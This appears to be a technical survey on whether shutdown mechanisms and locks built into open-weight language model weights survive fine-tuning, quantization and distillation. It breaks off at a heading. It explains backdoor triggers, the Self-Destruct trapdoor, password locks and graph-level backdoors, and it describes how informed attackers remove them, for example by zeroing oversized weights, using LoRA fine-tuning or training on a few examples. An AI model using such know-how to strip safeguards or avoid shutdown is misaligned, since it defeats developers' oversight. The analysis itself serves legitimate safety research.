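# Whether Shutdown Mechanisms Built into Model Weights Survive Fine-Tuning, Distillation and Quantization

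## What a shutdown mechanism in the weights is and what surviving means

A shutdown mechanism in the weights is a behaviour that a developer builds into an AI model so that the model stops, locks or breaks itself when a set condition arises. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so every copy of the model includes the mechanism, even on machines the developer has no access to. The people who run those machines can change the weights. Whether the mechanism still works afterwards depends on what they do to the model and on what they know and want.

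Most people use AI models through a company's servers, and the company can shut a model down by no longer serving it. OpenAI did this in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o and restored the earlier version after outside evaluators found the new one excessively sycophantic and prone to encourage self-harm. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast this with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download, run and change it. They counted more than three million downloads a month from the hosting site Hugging Face, and OpenAI cannot recall those copies. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, point out that deleting a model from a hosting site can deter many casual users, but a determined person can still get a copy that somebody saved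 or posted elsewhere. Release is in that sense irreversible, which complicates any law that requires a kill switch.

According to Casper and colleagues, it is trivial to disable safety software that a developer publishes alongside the weights, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests, because users can choose not to run it. Users cannot run the model without its weights, so a developer could build the shutdown mechanism into them. Katz, Alon and colleagues (2026) did this in *Safeguarding Language Models via Self-Destruct Trapdoor* by altering a few weights so that harmful requests cause a numerical error that halts the model. However durable the mechanism is, the developer cannot send a stop signal to a downloaded copy, because the copy needs no contact with any server. Something in the copy's own input, such as a phrase or a topic, has to trigger the shutdown.

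### How people change a model

A language model is a very long calculation. It turns text into numbers, combines them with its weights, often billions of them, and arrives at a probability for each word or word fragment that could come next. Nobody sets the weights by hand. Training usually starts from random ones. A program compares the model's predictions with real text and computes a single figure, the loss, which grows as the predictions get worse. Calculus then supplies the gradient, which gives for each weight the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. In the simplest version, the program moves each weight *w* a small way in the opposite direction:

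new *w* = old *w* − η × ∂L/∂*w*

Here L is the loss and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the move. One such update is a step.

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on new data, using the same update rule. The gradient depends only on how the model behaves on that data. If a hospital fine-tunes a model on medical notes that never contain the condition for the shutdown, the loss does not directly penalise the shutdown. It may still erode, because fine-tuning changes weights that the shutdown shares with the model's other behaviours. Someone who knows the condition can deliberately train the model not to shut down when it occurs.

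*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes the view of Jain and colleagues (2023) that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities and typically adds a thin "wrapper" on top of them. If so, routine fine-tuning might leave a shutdown mechanism intact underneath. But a mechanism that the developer added by fine-tuning might itself be only a wrapper, which further training could remove.

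Full fine-tuning updates every weight. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the weights and trains a small addition to them, called an adapter. For a weight matrix W with *d* rows and *d* columns, the adapter is the product BA of two narrow matrices, B with *r* columns and A with *r* rows. With *d* = 4,096 and *r* = 16, W holds about 16.8 million numbers and the adapter about 131,000, less than 1% as many. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, credit such methods with making fine-tuning accessible to individual developers, who now commonly share adapters as separate files. The original weights, including the planted mechanism, are all still present in the sum W + BA, but the user gets the behaviour of the sum.

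Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits by rounding it to the nearest value available in a coarser number format. In its plain form, it involves no training. Many current models come in a 16-bit format called BF16, while the 8-bit integer format INT8 has only 256 distinct values. People quantize models to make them smaller. At 16 bits each, 70 billion weights take up about 140 gigabytes, and at 4 bits they take up 35. The rounding changes nearly every weight slightly, regardless of what anyone wants the model to learn or forget.

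Distillation trains a new model, the student, to imitate the outputs of an existing one, the teacher, which stays unchanged. No weights need to pass between them, so a mechanism can reach the student only through the teacher's outputs, unless the student started from the same weights. Casper and colleagues list other changes that can impair a model's safeguards, including pruning (deleting some of the weights) and merging (combining the weights of several models).

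### Backdoors and triggers

Few researchers have tested shutdown mechanisms themselves. The most similar mechanism that has been widely studied is the backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Early triggers were odd words or strings. Li and colleagues find that triggers now also include long text templates, themes, cues that work across languages and numerical vectors fed directly into the model, and they prefer to think of a trigger as a conditional pattern rather than a single string.

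A backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish is very close to a shutdown. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, adding to the training text a small number of documents in which a trigger phrase preceded random gibberish. The models wrote normally until the trigger appeared, then produced gibberish. At every model size, 250 documents were enough, although they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text; 100 documents were not enough. The paper studies this as an attack that outsiders might carry out by planting text on the web, but a developer who controls the training data could presumably do it more easily. A crude shutdown therefore seems easy to plant, but that doesn't mean it will last.

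Papers on backdoors treat the person who plants a behaviour as the attacker and the person who removes it as the defender. With a shutdown mechanism the roles are reversed, because the developer plants the behaviour and an attacker may try to remove it. A successful defence against backdoors is therefore evidence that a shutdown mechanism might not survive. For the same reason, *trigger success rate* is a better term than the usual "attack success rate" for the share of triggered inputs on which the planted behaviour appears.

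### Three tests of survival

A shutdown mechanism has survived a change to the model only if it still fires when it should, it stays inactive when it shouldn't fire, and the model is still useful. All three tests are needed because a model can pass any one of them for the wrong reason. For example, a copy that breaks down on every input has a perfect trigger success rate.

In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues used a backdoor that switched a model's output from English to German, and their measures fit the first two tests well. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the language changes, and clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs on which it does not. They add a stricter check, near-trigger accuracy, which uses phrases that resemble the trigger but don't match it. This check matters a lot for a shutdown mechanism because a business running the model can't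 have it halt at every phrase that looks like the trigger.

A test of whether a shutdown mechanism survives also needs to measure whether the model is still useful. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for attempts to remove a model's refusals, limits how much ability the model may lose. Its search for the most damaging version of an attack includes only versions that lower the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a general test of knowledge and reasoning, by at most 10% relative to the original. Without such a limit, the search turns up models that readily agree to harmful requests but may be too impaired to help anyone carry them out. The same rule applies to shutdown mechanisms, because removing or preserving one achieves nothing if the model is too damaged to use. MMLU-Pro is a rough but fair guide to general ability. When MMLU-Pro scores fell by 10% or more, scores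 on four other benchmarks fell by as much in 79 to 89% of cases.

Usefulness also includes the freedom to adapt the model, which is much of the reason for publishing weights. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR, a training method meant to keep a model from accessing dangerous knowledge. The paper describes fine-tuning protected models on economics texts, then measuring both their accuracy in economics and the state of the safeguard. It concludes that strong protection can be compatible with harmless fine-tuning. A shutdown mechanism that lasted only because nobody could train the model further would fail this kind of test.

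Results also depend on when the model is tested. Souly and colleagues kept training models with the language-switching backdoor on clean text and saw its success rate decline slowly, at a pace that varied with how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the data. In one pair of models, the backdoor that faded faster at first was the stronger one after 3,000 steps, so a single measurement could have ranked the two either way, depending on when it was taken. *TamperTest*, a framework for testing safeguards in open-weight models, addresses this by tracking the model throughout fine-tuning instead of only before and after.

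### Four kinds of people who change a model

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, distinguish the average-case problem of whether an ordinary user will remove a safeguard by accident from the worst-case problem of whether any adversary can remove it on purpose. That division is too coarse for a shutdown mechanism, because a hidden trigger makes the adversary's knowledge so important, and it is worth distinguishing four kinds of people instead.

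The *routine user* fine-tunes, quantizes or distils a model for ordinary reasons and may never have heard of the mechanism. Hossain and colleagues call the damage these users do to safeguards *accidental tampering*. Routine users do not look for a change that would break the mechanism, or try again if it holds. But there may be many of them, and together they will try most of the common settings.

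The *blind remover* suspects that the model contains a shutdown mechanism but does not know the trigger. People who clean backdoors out of models are usually in this position. According to Li and colleagues, they typically have materials such as a small set of ordinary conversations, some examples of harmful requests with safe replies, or the weights of a related model. Li and colleagues warn that the clean-up may fail or backfire if these materials rest on a wrong idea of the planted behaviour. Blind removers also have trouble knowing when they are done. They can check that the model is still useful, but if it never shuts down in their tests, either the mechanism is gone or the tests may not have included the trigger.

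The *informed remover* knows the trigger or the design, perhaps from a published paper, a leak or close study of the weights. Someone who knows the trigger can test the model after each removal attempt and continue until the shutdown no longer occurs. Qi and colleagues argue that anyone who claims a defence resists adversaries must test it against attacks of this type, designed specifically to defeat it. A developer who relies on secrecy has to explain why people with all the model's weights would not discover the secret.

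The *distiller* trains a new model on the old one's outputs and doesn't need to find or remove the shutdown mechanism. The question is whether the new model inherits it. The distiller must collect a large body of outputs, pay for the training, and accept the loss of any abilities the new model doesn't learn.

Saying that a mechanism "survived" is meaningless without specifying which of these people it survived. The same mechanism might last through years of routine use, yet someone who knows about it and wants to remove it might do so in an afternoon. Qi and colleagues draw a comparison with the ratings of burglary-resistant safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, but it doesn't cover other tools or longer attempts. A claim about a shutdown mechanism could be just as specific. For example, it could state that the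 mechanism still fires on a given share of triggers after a given number of steps of LoRA fine-tuning on ordinary conversations, by someone who does not know the trigger.

Their case study of TAR shows how a vaguer claim can mislead. The original evaluation tested the method against 28 "adversaries" and reported the average result. Twenty of them used the same fine-tuning approach on the same biology dataset, with different settings. Two used LoRA, which both teams found got past the safeguard, but those two counted for little in the average. Someone trying to remove the safeguard would simply choose LoRA. The average might still be defensible as a forecast of routine use, if the 28 settings resembled what users do.

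### What a clean test result allows

A shutdown mechanism that never fails in a small test may still fail fairly often in use. Suppose a tester gives a changed model 100 triggered inputs and the shutdown fires every time. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from a study. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^100. At *p* = 3% that chance is almost 5%, so at 95% confidence the tester can rule out only failure rates above about 3%. In general, after *n* trials without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as roughly 3/*n* at the same confidence level. Showing that failures are rarer than one in a thousand therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

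The same limit applies to false alarms. A model that never shuts down on 100 harmless test prompts may still shut down on 3% of harmless prompts in the long run, or 300 times a day for a business that sends it 10,000 a day. Katz and colleagues tuned their mechanism on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, which is a sensible number for choosing settings but too few to guarantee a low failure rate.

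A second calculation is about copies rather than prompts. Suppose people make 1,000 modified versions of a model and 99% of them keep the mechanism, leaving ten without it. That is good enough for a developer who hopes to halt most of the copies in ordinary use, but someone trying to remove the mechanism needs only one of the ten. For a 95% chance that all 1,000 versions keep the mechanism, the failure rate for each would have to be about one in 20,000, again assuming independence. Showing experimentally that the rate is that low would take nearly 60,000 modified versions without a single failure, each requiring its own fine-tuning run.

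Luck can help someone remove a safeguard, though removal doesn't depend on it. Qi and colleagues repeated three of the published fine-tuning attacks on TAR five times each, changing only the random seed, which fixes details such as the order of the training examples. The original evaluation had reported that two of the three attacks failed completely. In the repeats, the best run of each attack recovered most of the knowledge that the safeguard was meant to block.

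### Removal cost

Because a yes-or-no verdict on survival is so easily overturned, many researchers instead ask how hard a safeguard is to remove. This approach dates back at least to 2022, when *Self-Destructing Models* set out to make published models harder to adapt to harmful ends. Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning on enough data can remove any model's safeguards, so protection can at most make removal sufficiently onerous. For a shutdown mechanism, the difficulty is measured by the data, computing power and skill that removal requires, and by how much ability the model loses in the process.

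The computing an attacker needs is the easiest part of the effort to measure, often as a number of fine-tuning steps. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) examines whether removing harmful information from a model guarantees that an attacker will need many updates to restore the behaviour. It distinguishes what a model reveals on release from how it changes under further training. The same distinction applies to a shutdown mechanism, which may work perfectly at release and still be easy to remove with further training.

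Fine-tuning steps are cheap, at least for small models. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, estimates that the 10,000 steps of fine-tuning in *Deep Ignorance* cost about $200, or two cents a step. The post adds that nobody knows how the number of steps needed will grow with the size of the model. Failed attempts add to the cost. Hossain and colleagues ran 40 trials for each pair of model and attack to find settings that worked, and 40 runs at $200 would cost $8,000. That is a significant expense for a hobbyist, but very little compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars that, according to Bengio and colleagues, it costs to develop a leading model.

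Published estimates of the effort needed to remove a trained behavior mostly concern refusals, in which a model turns down harmful requests. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites one team that used LoRA to undo the safety training of a 70-billion-weight Llama 2 model for under $200 of computing, and another that needed roughly a hundred examples. These figures are a reasonable first estimate for an informed remover, who, like these teams, knows what to change and can tell when it has changed. They are probably too low for a blind remover, because making a harmful request reveals a refusal but not a hidden trigger.

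It is harder to estimate how much the need for data and skill hinders removal. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, but they leave open whether getting suitable training data is a real obstacle. Lack of skill does hold many people back, but only until someone else removes the shutdown mechanism and posts the resulting model for them to download. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards already exist.

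## Ways to build a shutdown into the weights

A developer has at least five ways to build a shutdown into a model, and they differ mainly in what triggers it. The model can stop when the input contains a secret phrase. It can also stop when its internal state meets some condition, such as resembling the state that harmful requests produce. A lock can keep the model useless until someone supplies a key. A model can also be built to fail only when someone fine-tunes it. Finally, a developer can train a model to accept being shut down, which leaves the stopping to someone else. For an open-weight model, each design is only as good as the protection it still gives against someone who can read and change every weight.

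### A secret phrase

The gibberish backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted is one of the simplest versions of this design. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random word fragments. A model trained to predict such documents learns that gibberish follows the trigger. They measured the effect with perplexity, which rises as text becomes harder to predict. They treated a rise of more than 50 as noticeable damage, and with 250 poisoned documents the rise passed 200 at every model size. The design comes from *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), where poisoned models still answered up to 100% of triggered prompts with gibberish after the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Without the trigger, they behaved like unpoisoned models.

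Developers can also do this openly to their own models. *Gaperon* (2025) describes a family of English and French models whose developers planted two harmless triggers, each of three Latin words, that switch the output to French or German. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, switched language on more than 89% of triggered inputs, and the two larger ones did so on more than 98%. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traces how the French trigger works inside the 8-billion-parameter version. The first 10 to 20% of the layers combine the trigger words. A signal then travels through the middle layers along directions that the model does not use to tell languages apart, and the last stage turns it into French. A model with a shutdown phrase would also have to recognise the phrase, carry the signal and change the output, so the mechanism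 would probably involve many layers too.

A shutdown phrase works only if it reaches the model's input, and whoever runs a downloaded copy controls that input. An operator who wants the model to keep running won't type it. Someone else could try to insert it, perhaps through a web page the model reads, but anyone who learned the phrase could halt other people's copies the same way.

A 2024 blog post, *Backdoors might be good for AI safety*, proposed a backdoor as an emergency switch, in which chosen trigger words would make the model write a command that ends the program. Because a language model only produces text, this version works only if the surrounding software executes the command. A backdoor that makes the model output gibberish does not depend on that software. The post also describes two other weaknesses. If a model had already copied itself to many machines, somebody would have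 to deliver the trigger to each one. Retraining can also easily remove a backdoor, even one that is very hard to detect.

### A halt set off by the model's internal state

Katz and colleagues built a trapdoor called Self-Destruct that responds to the numbers a model computes while producing its answer, so nobody needs to type a phrase to trigger it. At each layer, the model represents every token (a word or word fragment) as a vector *h*, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. Harmful and harmless requests tend to produce different vectors, and the trapdoor uses that difference to cause an arithmetic error.

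The error happens in an attention head, one of the many small units that relate tokens to each other. A head multiplies each token's vector by two weight matrices to get a query and a key:

*q* = *h*W_q and *k* = *h*W_k

The dot product of one token's query and another's key scores how much the first token should draw on the second. The softmax function then turns the scores into shares that add up to one.

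Katz and colleagues alter W_q and W_k in a single head. They run harmless prompts through the model, collect the vectors that arrive at that head's layer and stack them as the rows of a matrix H. A standard factorisation, the singular value decomposition, then gives a set of perpendicular directions ranked by how strongly the harmless vectors use them. Some directions go almost unused. With these as the columns of a matrix V₀,

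HV₀ ≈ 0

Next they take the vectors H′ from harmful prompts and compute Z = H′V₀, which is the part of the harmful vectors that lies in the unused directions. A second decomposition finds where that part is largest. Because harmful prompts vary a lot, they sort them into groups and repeat this step for each group; eight groups with one direction apiece worked well on all their models. They write the resulting directions into a matrix W′, multiply it by a large number, the destruction factor, and add it to both weight matrices:

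*q* = *h*(W_q + W′) and *k* = *h*(W_k + W′)

For a harmless prompt *h*W′ should be close to zero, so the query and key barely change. For a harmful one, both become enormous.

BF16, the format these models use, can hold numbers up to about 3.39 × 10³⁸. The trapdoor is designed to produce a query and a key that each have a length near the square root of that limit, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, so that both fit in the format but their dot product is too large. For Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, the destruction factor was 10¹⁸. Considering only one direction, a vector with a component of size *a* along it contributes about *a*² × 10³⁶ to the dot product, which exceeds the limit once *a* passes about 18. The hardware then records infinity. Further arithmetic on infinity produces NaN ("not a number"), which spreads through the remaining layers to the scores for the next token.

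The head keeps working normally only if *h*W′ is extremely close to 0. A harmless vector with a leftover component of 0.001 would produce a score of about 10³⁰, and softmax would give all the attention to a single token. Katz and colleagues argue that softmax limits the harm from moderate increases, but this one is far larger. The altered head may therefore be of little use even on harmless prompts, leaving the model to rely on its other heads.

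What the user sees after an overflow depends on the software. Chat programs often sample each token at random according to the model's probabilities. In the widely used Transformers library, sampling from NaNs raises an error and stops the program. Greedy decoding instead takes the token with the highest score. When the scores are NaN, it returns the same token every time, so Llama-3 models print a row of exclamation marks. Katz and colleagues used greedy decoding in their experiments so that the halts would not crash the test program. They add that TensorFlow, another framework, usually raises an error or passes the invalid numbers along, depending on the operation. In their appendix, they report the same behaviour on several Nvidia chips, on Apple hardware and in vLLM, a popular program for serving models, but in their limitations section they describe cross-platform performance as untested.

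With either decoding method, the halt ends only the current answer and does not change the weights. The next harmless prompt should run normally, and an operator can write software that catches the error and continues. The trapdoor is therefore closer to a very firm refusal than to a permanent off switch.

### How well the trapdoor works

Katz and colleagues tested ten models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, from the Falcon3, Llama-3.2, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 families. They used 500 harmless and 260 harmful prompts to find the directions, then chose the layer, head and destruction factor on a smaller tuning set. On that set, the trapdoor stopped a larger share of harmful prompts than harmless ones, by more than 97 percentage points for every model.

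Results on other data were less clear-cut. The table covers six of the ten models and averages the figures over four sets of attack prompts and four sets of harmless questions.

| Model | Attacks that succeed, original model | Attacks that succeed, with trapdoor | Harmless questions refused, with trapdoor | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon3-7B | 10.8% | 6.5% | 0% | +17.8 |
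| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.8% | 11.8% | 0.5% | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28.8% | 6.3% | 20.8% | +3.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 44.8% | 8.3% | 3.8% | −3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.3% | 4.3% | 12.8% | −5.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14.5% | 4.5% | 3.5% | 0.0 |

The trapdoor reduced successful attacks on all ten models, and on eight of them it did at least as well on average as every defence it was compared with. One of the larger drops was on Mistral-7B, where the success rate of prompts from AutoDAN, an automated jailbreaking tool, fell from 54% to 1%. But the success rate of prompts that try to override the model's instructions fell only from 21% to 20% on Mistral-7B, and it rose from 13% to 18% on Llama-3.2-1B.

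False halts are the bigger worry for anyone using such a model. Llama-3.2-3B refused about a fifth of harmless questions, and more than a third of those about everyday physical common sense. This may be because other harmless prompts use directions that the construction counts as unused. If each prompt supplies one vector, 500 harmless prompts can cover at most 500 of the 2,048 independent directions in Llama-3.2-1B's vectors, so at least three quarters would count as unused.

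The accuracy figures may be unreliable because each question set had only 100 prompts and the scores probably reflected something besides knowledge, such as the format of the answers. Falcon3-7B's score on science questions rose from 42% to 86% with the trapdoor, which is very unlikely to have taught it any science, and the unmodified Llama-3.2-3B averaged only 7%.

The same construction can also halt a model when the prompt contains a secret phrase. Katz and colleagues replaced the harmful prompts with harmless sentences that ended in a passcode, and recalibrated two small models. The passcode "CRASH THE SYSTEM" raised the halt rate by 100 percentage points on Gemma-2-2B and 97 on Qwen2.5-3B. Random strings of 12 to 20 characters worked about as well. This version requires no training, only a calculation and an edit to the weights.

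### Fine-tuning a model that contains the trapdoor

Katz and colleagues also tried to fine-tune models containing the trapdoor on example answers. They used batches of 1 to 10 examples, two optimisers, different settings for gradient clipping (which caps oversized gradients) and three kinds of Nvidia chip. They trained on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers, and in separate runs on the harmful and harmless halves of their calibration dataset. Every run failed at the first step because the gradients were NaN for every example, including harmless ones that do not set off the trapdoor when the model is only answering. They attribute this to the huge values, which make the gradients unstable. A gradient-guided search for jailbreak prompts failed for the same reason.

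The paper presents this as robustness to fine-tuning. In one sense the mechanism survived, because no training took place that could have removed it. But the model is less useful, because a hospital could no longer adapt it to its own medical notes. The failure is also easy to notice, and a routine user whose first training step produces only NaNs will look for the cause or switch to another model.

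Anyone who inspected the weights could probably find the trapdoor and remove it. Ordinary weights in the Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2 models rarely exceed two digits, while the trapdoor's are larger by many orders of magnitude. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that an informed user could spot them and set them to zero, and they call the defence relatively easy to uncover and revert for anyone with access to the weights. Their fine-tuning test therefore assumes an attacker who doesn't know about the trapdoor or inspect the weights. The test doesn't cover LoRA, training after someone has repaired the altered head, or number formats other than BF16. For future work, they suggest spreading the trapdoor over several layers so that there is no single point to attack, though each part would presumably still stand out by its size.

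### Locks that need a key

A model with a shutdown phrase works until somebody stops it, whereas a locked model doesn't work until the operator unlocks it. In principle, a lock suits open weights better, because the developer doesn't have to get a signal to a copy that somebody else controls.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, built locks of this kind by fine-tuning. They trained a strong model on examples that paired its own answers with prompts containing a password, and a much weaker model's answers with prompts that had no password. The strong model learned to use its full ability only when it saw the password. Without it, a 7-billion-parameter coding model wrote code as badly as a model with 1 billion parameters. A user without the password would get poor answers, with no error or refusal to suggest that the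 model could do better.

Experiments on password-locked models tested whether fine-tuning could bring out hidden abilities without the password. For tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and training on 512 examples was not much better than training on four. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples. Examples from a mediocre model worked less well, but the unlocked models still outperformed the model that supplied them. When good examples were lacking but answers could be graded, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better answers, often recovered most of the ability. Training on one locked task could also unlock others, including tasks locked with a different password.

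A password lock offers very little protection once the weights are public. The full ability is still in the file, and training on a few examples restores it. Even someone removing the lock without knowing its details can tell when it is coming off, because it affects every ordinary prompt and the answers get better. Greenblatt and colleagues built their locks for testing, not protection, so a lock designed to resist training might do better.

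*LOCKET* (He, Duddu and Asokan, 2025) drops the password and lets the company that runs the model control access. It is designed for chatbot services that want to charge separately for features such as mathematics or coding. Each feature has a small adapter trained to make the model refuse to use that feature. When a customer logs in, the company's software checks which features the customer has paid for and attaches the adapters for the rest. The base model stays frozen and unlocked.

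Attaching several adapters at once made the model answer every prompt with a string of apologies, because the adapters' tendencies to refuse added up. He and colleagues solved this by limiting the combined adapter in each layer. They measured the most that each adapter could stretch any input vector, took the largest of these values, and scaled the combination down if its own maximum stretch exceeded a set fraction of that value. The model then refused all requests for locked features and lost at most 7% of its performance on unlocked features. Jailbreak prompts got past the locks at most 5% of the time, while many of the same attacks succeeded more than half the time against password locks on the same models.

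These results apply only to customers who send prompts and receive answers. He and colleagues point out that an attacker who has the weights can use fine-tuning to reactivate locked features in earlier designs, and they rule this out by assuming that the attacker does not have them. If the company published both the base model and the adapters, people could leave the adapters off and have a fully usable model. If it instead merged the adapters into the weights and published only the result, the refusals would be part of the file, but fine-tuning could remove them with little compute, as it can other trained refusals.

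A lock can also work by withholding some of the weights. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called AdaLoc, which ranks the neurons in each layer by the total size of their weights and replaces the weights of the top 5% with zeros in the distributed file. The missing values are the key, which stays in protected hardware meant to keep its contents secret even from the machine's owner. ResNet-152, an image classifier, sorted pictures into 100 categories with 88.9% accuracy with the key and 1.0% without it, no better than guessing.

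AdaLoc's main advantage is that the owner can routinely update the model without breaking the lock. Fine-tuning changes the weights that earlier locks depended on. After Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models with three such locks on a ten-category image dataset, the models were 80 to 93% accurate without their keys. AdaLoc avoids this by letting authorised training change only the weights in the key, so every update stays inside the protected hardware and the public part of the model never changes. For image models, this restricted training usually came close to full fine-tuning and sometimes beat it, but on one language task it fell up to eight points short.

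The paper supports the lock with a theorem that limits how much a network's output can vary with its weights. Removing the largest 5% of weights lowers the main term of that limit by at least 5% per layer, or at least 46% over 12 layers (0.95¹² ≈ 0.54). The experiments, rather than the theorem, show that the locked model drops to guessing.

Wang and colleagues also tested an attacker who holds the locked file and up to 20% of the training data. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, fine-tuning recovered at most 28.3% accuracy, compared with 92.6% for authorised users. However, a fifth of Fashion-MNIST is 12,000 pictures, and even a simple classifier trained from scratch on that many gets roughly 80% right. The attack therefore seems weak, and its failure is limited evidence that the lock would hold. For distillation and pruning, they relied on the analysis of an earlier lock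 instead of running new tests. They also left out attackers who exploit knowledge of how AdaLoc chooses its key. All their models were classifiers, which assign labels and do not write text.

AdaLoc works only if the developer withholds the key weights, which leaves the public with an incomplete model that people can use only on hardware the developer trusts. The key weights may also be too large for that hardware's secure memory. Wang and colleagues report that a trusted application typically has about 10 megabytes of it, whereas 5% of the weights in a 7-billion-weight language model would take up 700 megabytes at 16 bits each.

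### Models that fail when fine-tuned or accept shutdown

Developers can also make training itself trigger the failure. *Self-Destructive Language Models* introduces SEAM, a training method meant to produce models that keep their abilities for legitimate tasks but degrade badly when someone fine-tunes them on harmful data. The trapdoor of Katz and colleagues also breaks under fine-tuning, whatever the data.

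Training a model to accept shutdown addresses the separate worry that a capable AI agent might prevent people from turning it off because it could not pursue its goals afterwards. *The shutdown problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes training agents to have no preference between courses of action of different lengths, so that they have no reason to delay a shutdown. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, discusses the more unusual idea of making shutdown the AI's main goal and asks when that would be wise. Neither disposition would stop a copy whose operator wants it to run, because each only keeps the model from interfering with an off switch that the operator controls.

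### Logic that is in the file but not in the weights

A model file can contain code as well as weights, and it isn't always obvious which of them produces a behaviour. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malicious code hidden in a model file, which can run as soon as someone loads the file, from a backdoor that the model learned in training. Conventional malware scanners are the first line of defence against hidden code, but they help much less with a learned backdoor, which consists only of numbers. The Self-Destruct trapdoor also consists only of numbers, so it works even in file formats that store no executable code.

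*ShadowLogic* (Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring, 2025) falls between these two categories. It leaves the weights unchanged and adds operations to the model's computation graph, the list of operations that the software performs on the weights. Some formats, including the widely used ONNX, store the graph together with the weights. The added operations check the prompt for a trigger phrase and, if it is present, shift the model's internal vectors in a direction that suppresses refusals. Two small models, Phi-3 mini and Llama 3.2 3B, originally complied with none of the harmful test prompts, but with the trigger they complied with 62% and 70%, respectively. Answers took only 1.2% longer. An earlier demonstration used the same kind of change to make Phi-3 mini print a fixed sentence, so a graph that halts the model when the prompt contains a given phrase looks feasible.

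Such a shutdown would be in the downloaded file, and someone who ran the file unmodified would have trouble telling it from a shutdown in the weights. Fine-tuning might also leave it in place, since training changes the weights and not the list of operations. Schulz and colleagues did not test this on language models, but they cite earlier work on image networks that identify people, which suggests that changes to the graph can survive further training. However, many programs read only the weights and supply their own operations for the model's architecture, so a user who transferred the weights to one of these would unknowingly lose the shutdown.

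## Ordinary fine-tuning and planted triggers

Planted triggers often survive some fine-tuning because training on data that never contains the trigger does not directly penalise a shutdown. How much this protects the planted behaviour depends on what else in the model it relies on.

### Why training can miss a trigger

Suppose a single unit decides whether a model shuts down. Its input *x* is 1 when the trigger phrase is present and 0 when it is absent, and the probability of a shutdown is

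*p* = σ(*wx* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

With *w* = 10 and *b* = −5, the unit shuts the model down 99.3% of the time when the phrase is present and 0.7% of the time when it isn't.

A hospital now fine-tunes the model on medical notes. None of them contains the phrase, and in every example the right thing to do is to carry on, so the loss is −log(1 − *p*). The gradients are

∂L/∂*w* = *p* × *x* and ∂L/∂*b* = *p*

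Since *x* is 0 in all the notes, the gradient for *w* is exactly zero, and *w* stays at 10 however long the hospital trains.

Many training programs also apply weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step whether or not it has a gradient. Each step multiplies the weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ the decay setting. With η = 0.00001 and λ = 0.1, the multiplier is 0.999999, so the weight keeps about 99% of its size after 10,000 steps and would take nearly 700,000 steps to halve.

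The weak point is *b*, which has a small positive gradient on every ordinary example, so training pushes it down. If *b* fell from −5 to −11, the trigger would work only 27% of the time, even with *w* unchanged. With one unit, this would take extremely long because the gradient shrinks along with *p*. In a real model, however, many weights together do what *b* does here. These weights are also used for other tasks, and fine-tuning for those tasks can move them much further.

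In a real model, *x* is also not always exactly zero, because the words of a trigger phrase turn up in other text. Under the simplest update rule, a tiny gradient causes a tiny change. AdamW, a popular alternative, divides each weight's average gradient by the typical size of its recent gradients, so a weight with tiny but consistent gradients moves about as far per step as one with large gradients. At a learning rate of 0.00001, 10,000 steps in the same direction could move a weight by about 0.1, which is more than the size of a typical weight in a large language model.

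The same reasoning extends to a whole network. Let *g*_b be the gradient of the loss on triggered examples and *g*_c the gradient on the user's clean data. One small step of ordinary fine-tuning changes the loss on triggered examples by about

ΔL_b ≈ −η (*g*_b · *g*_c)

If the gradient from ordinary fine-tuning is at right angles to the gradient for the planted behaviour, fine-tuning doesn't affect the behaviour. Fine-tuning weakens the behaviour if the gradients point in opposing directions and strengthens it if they point in similar directions.

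### From Sleeper Agents to coding agents

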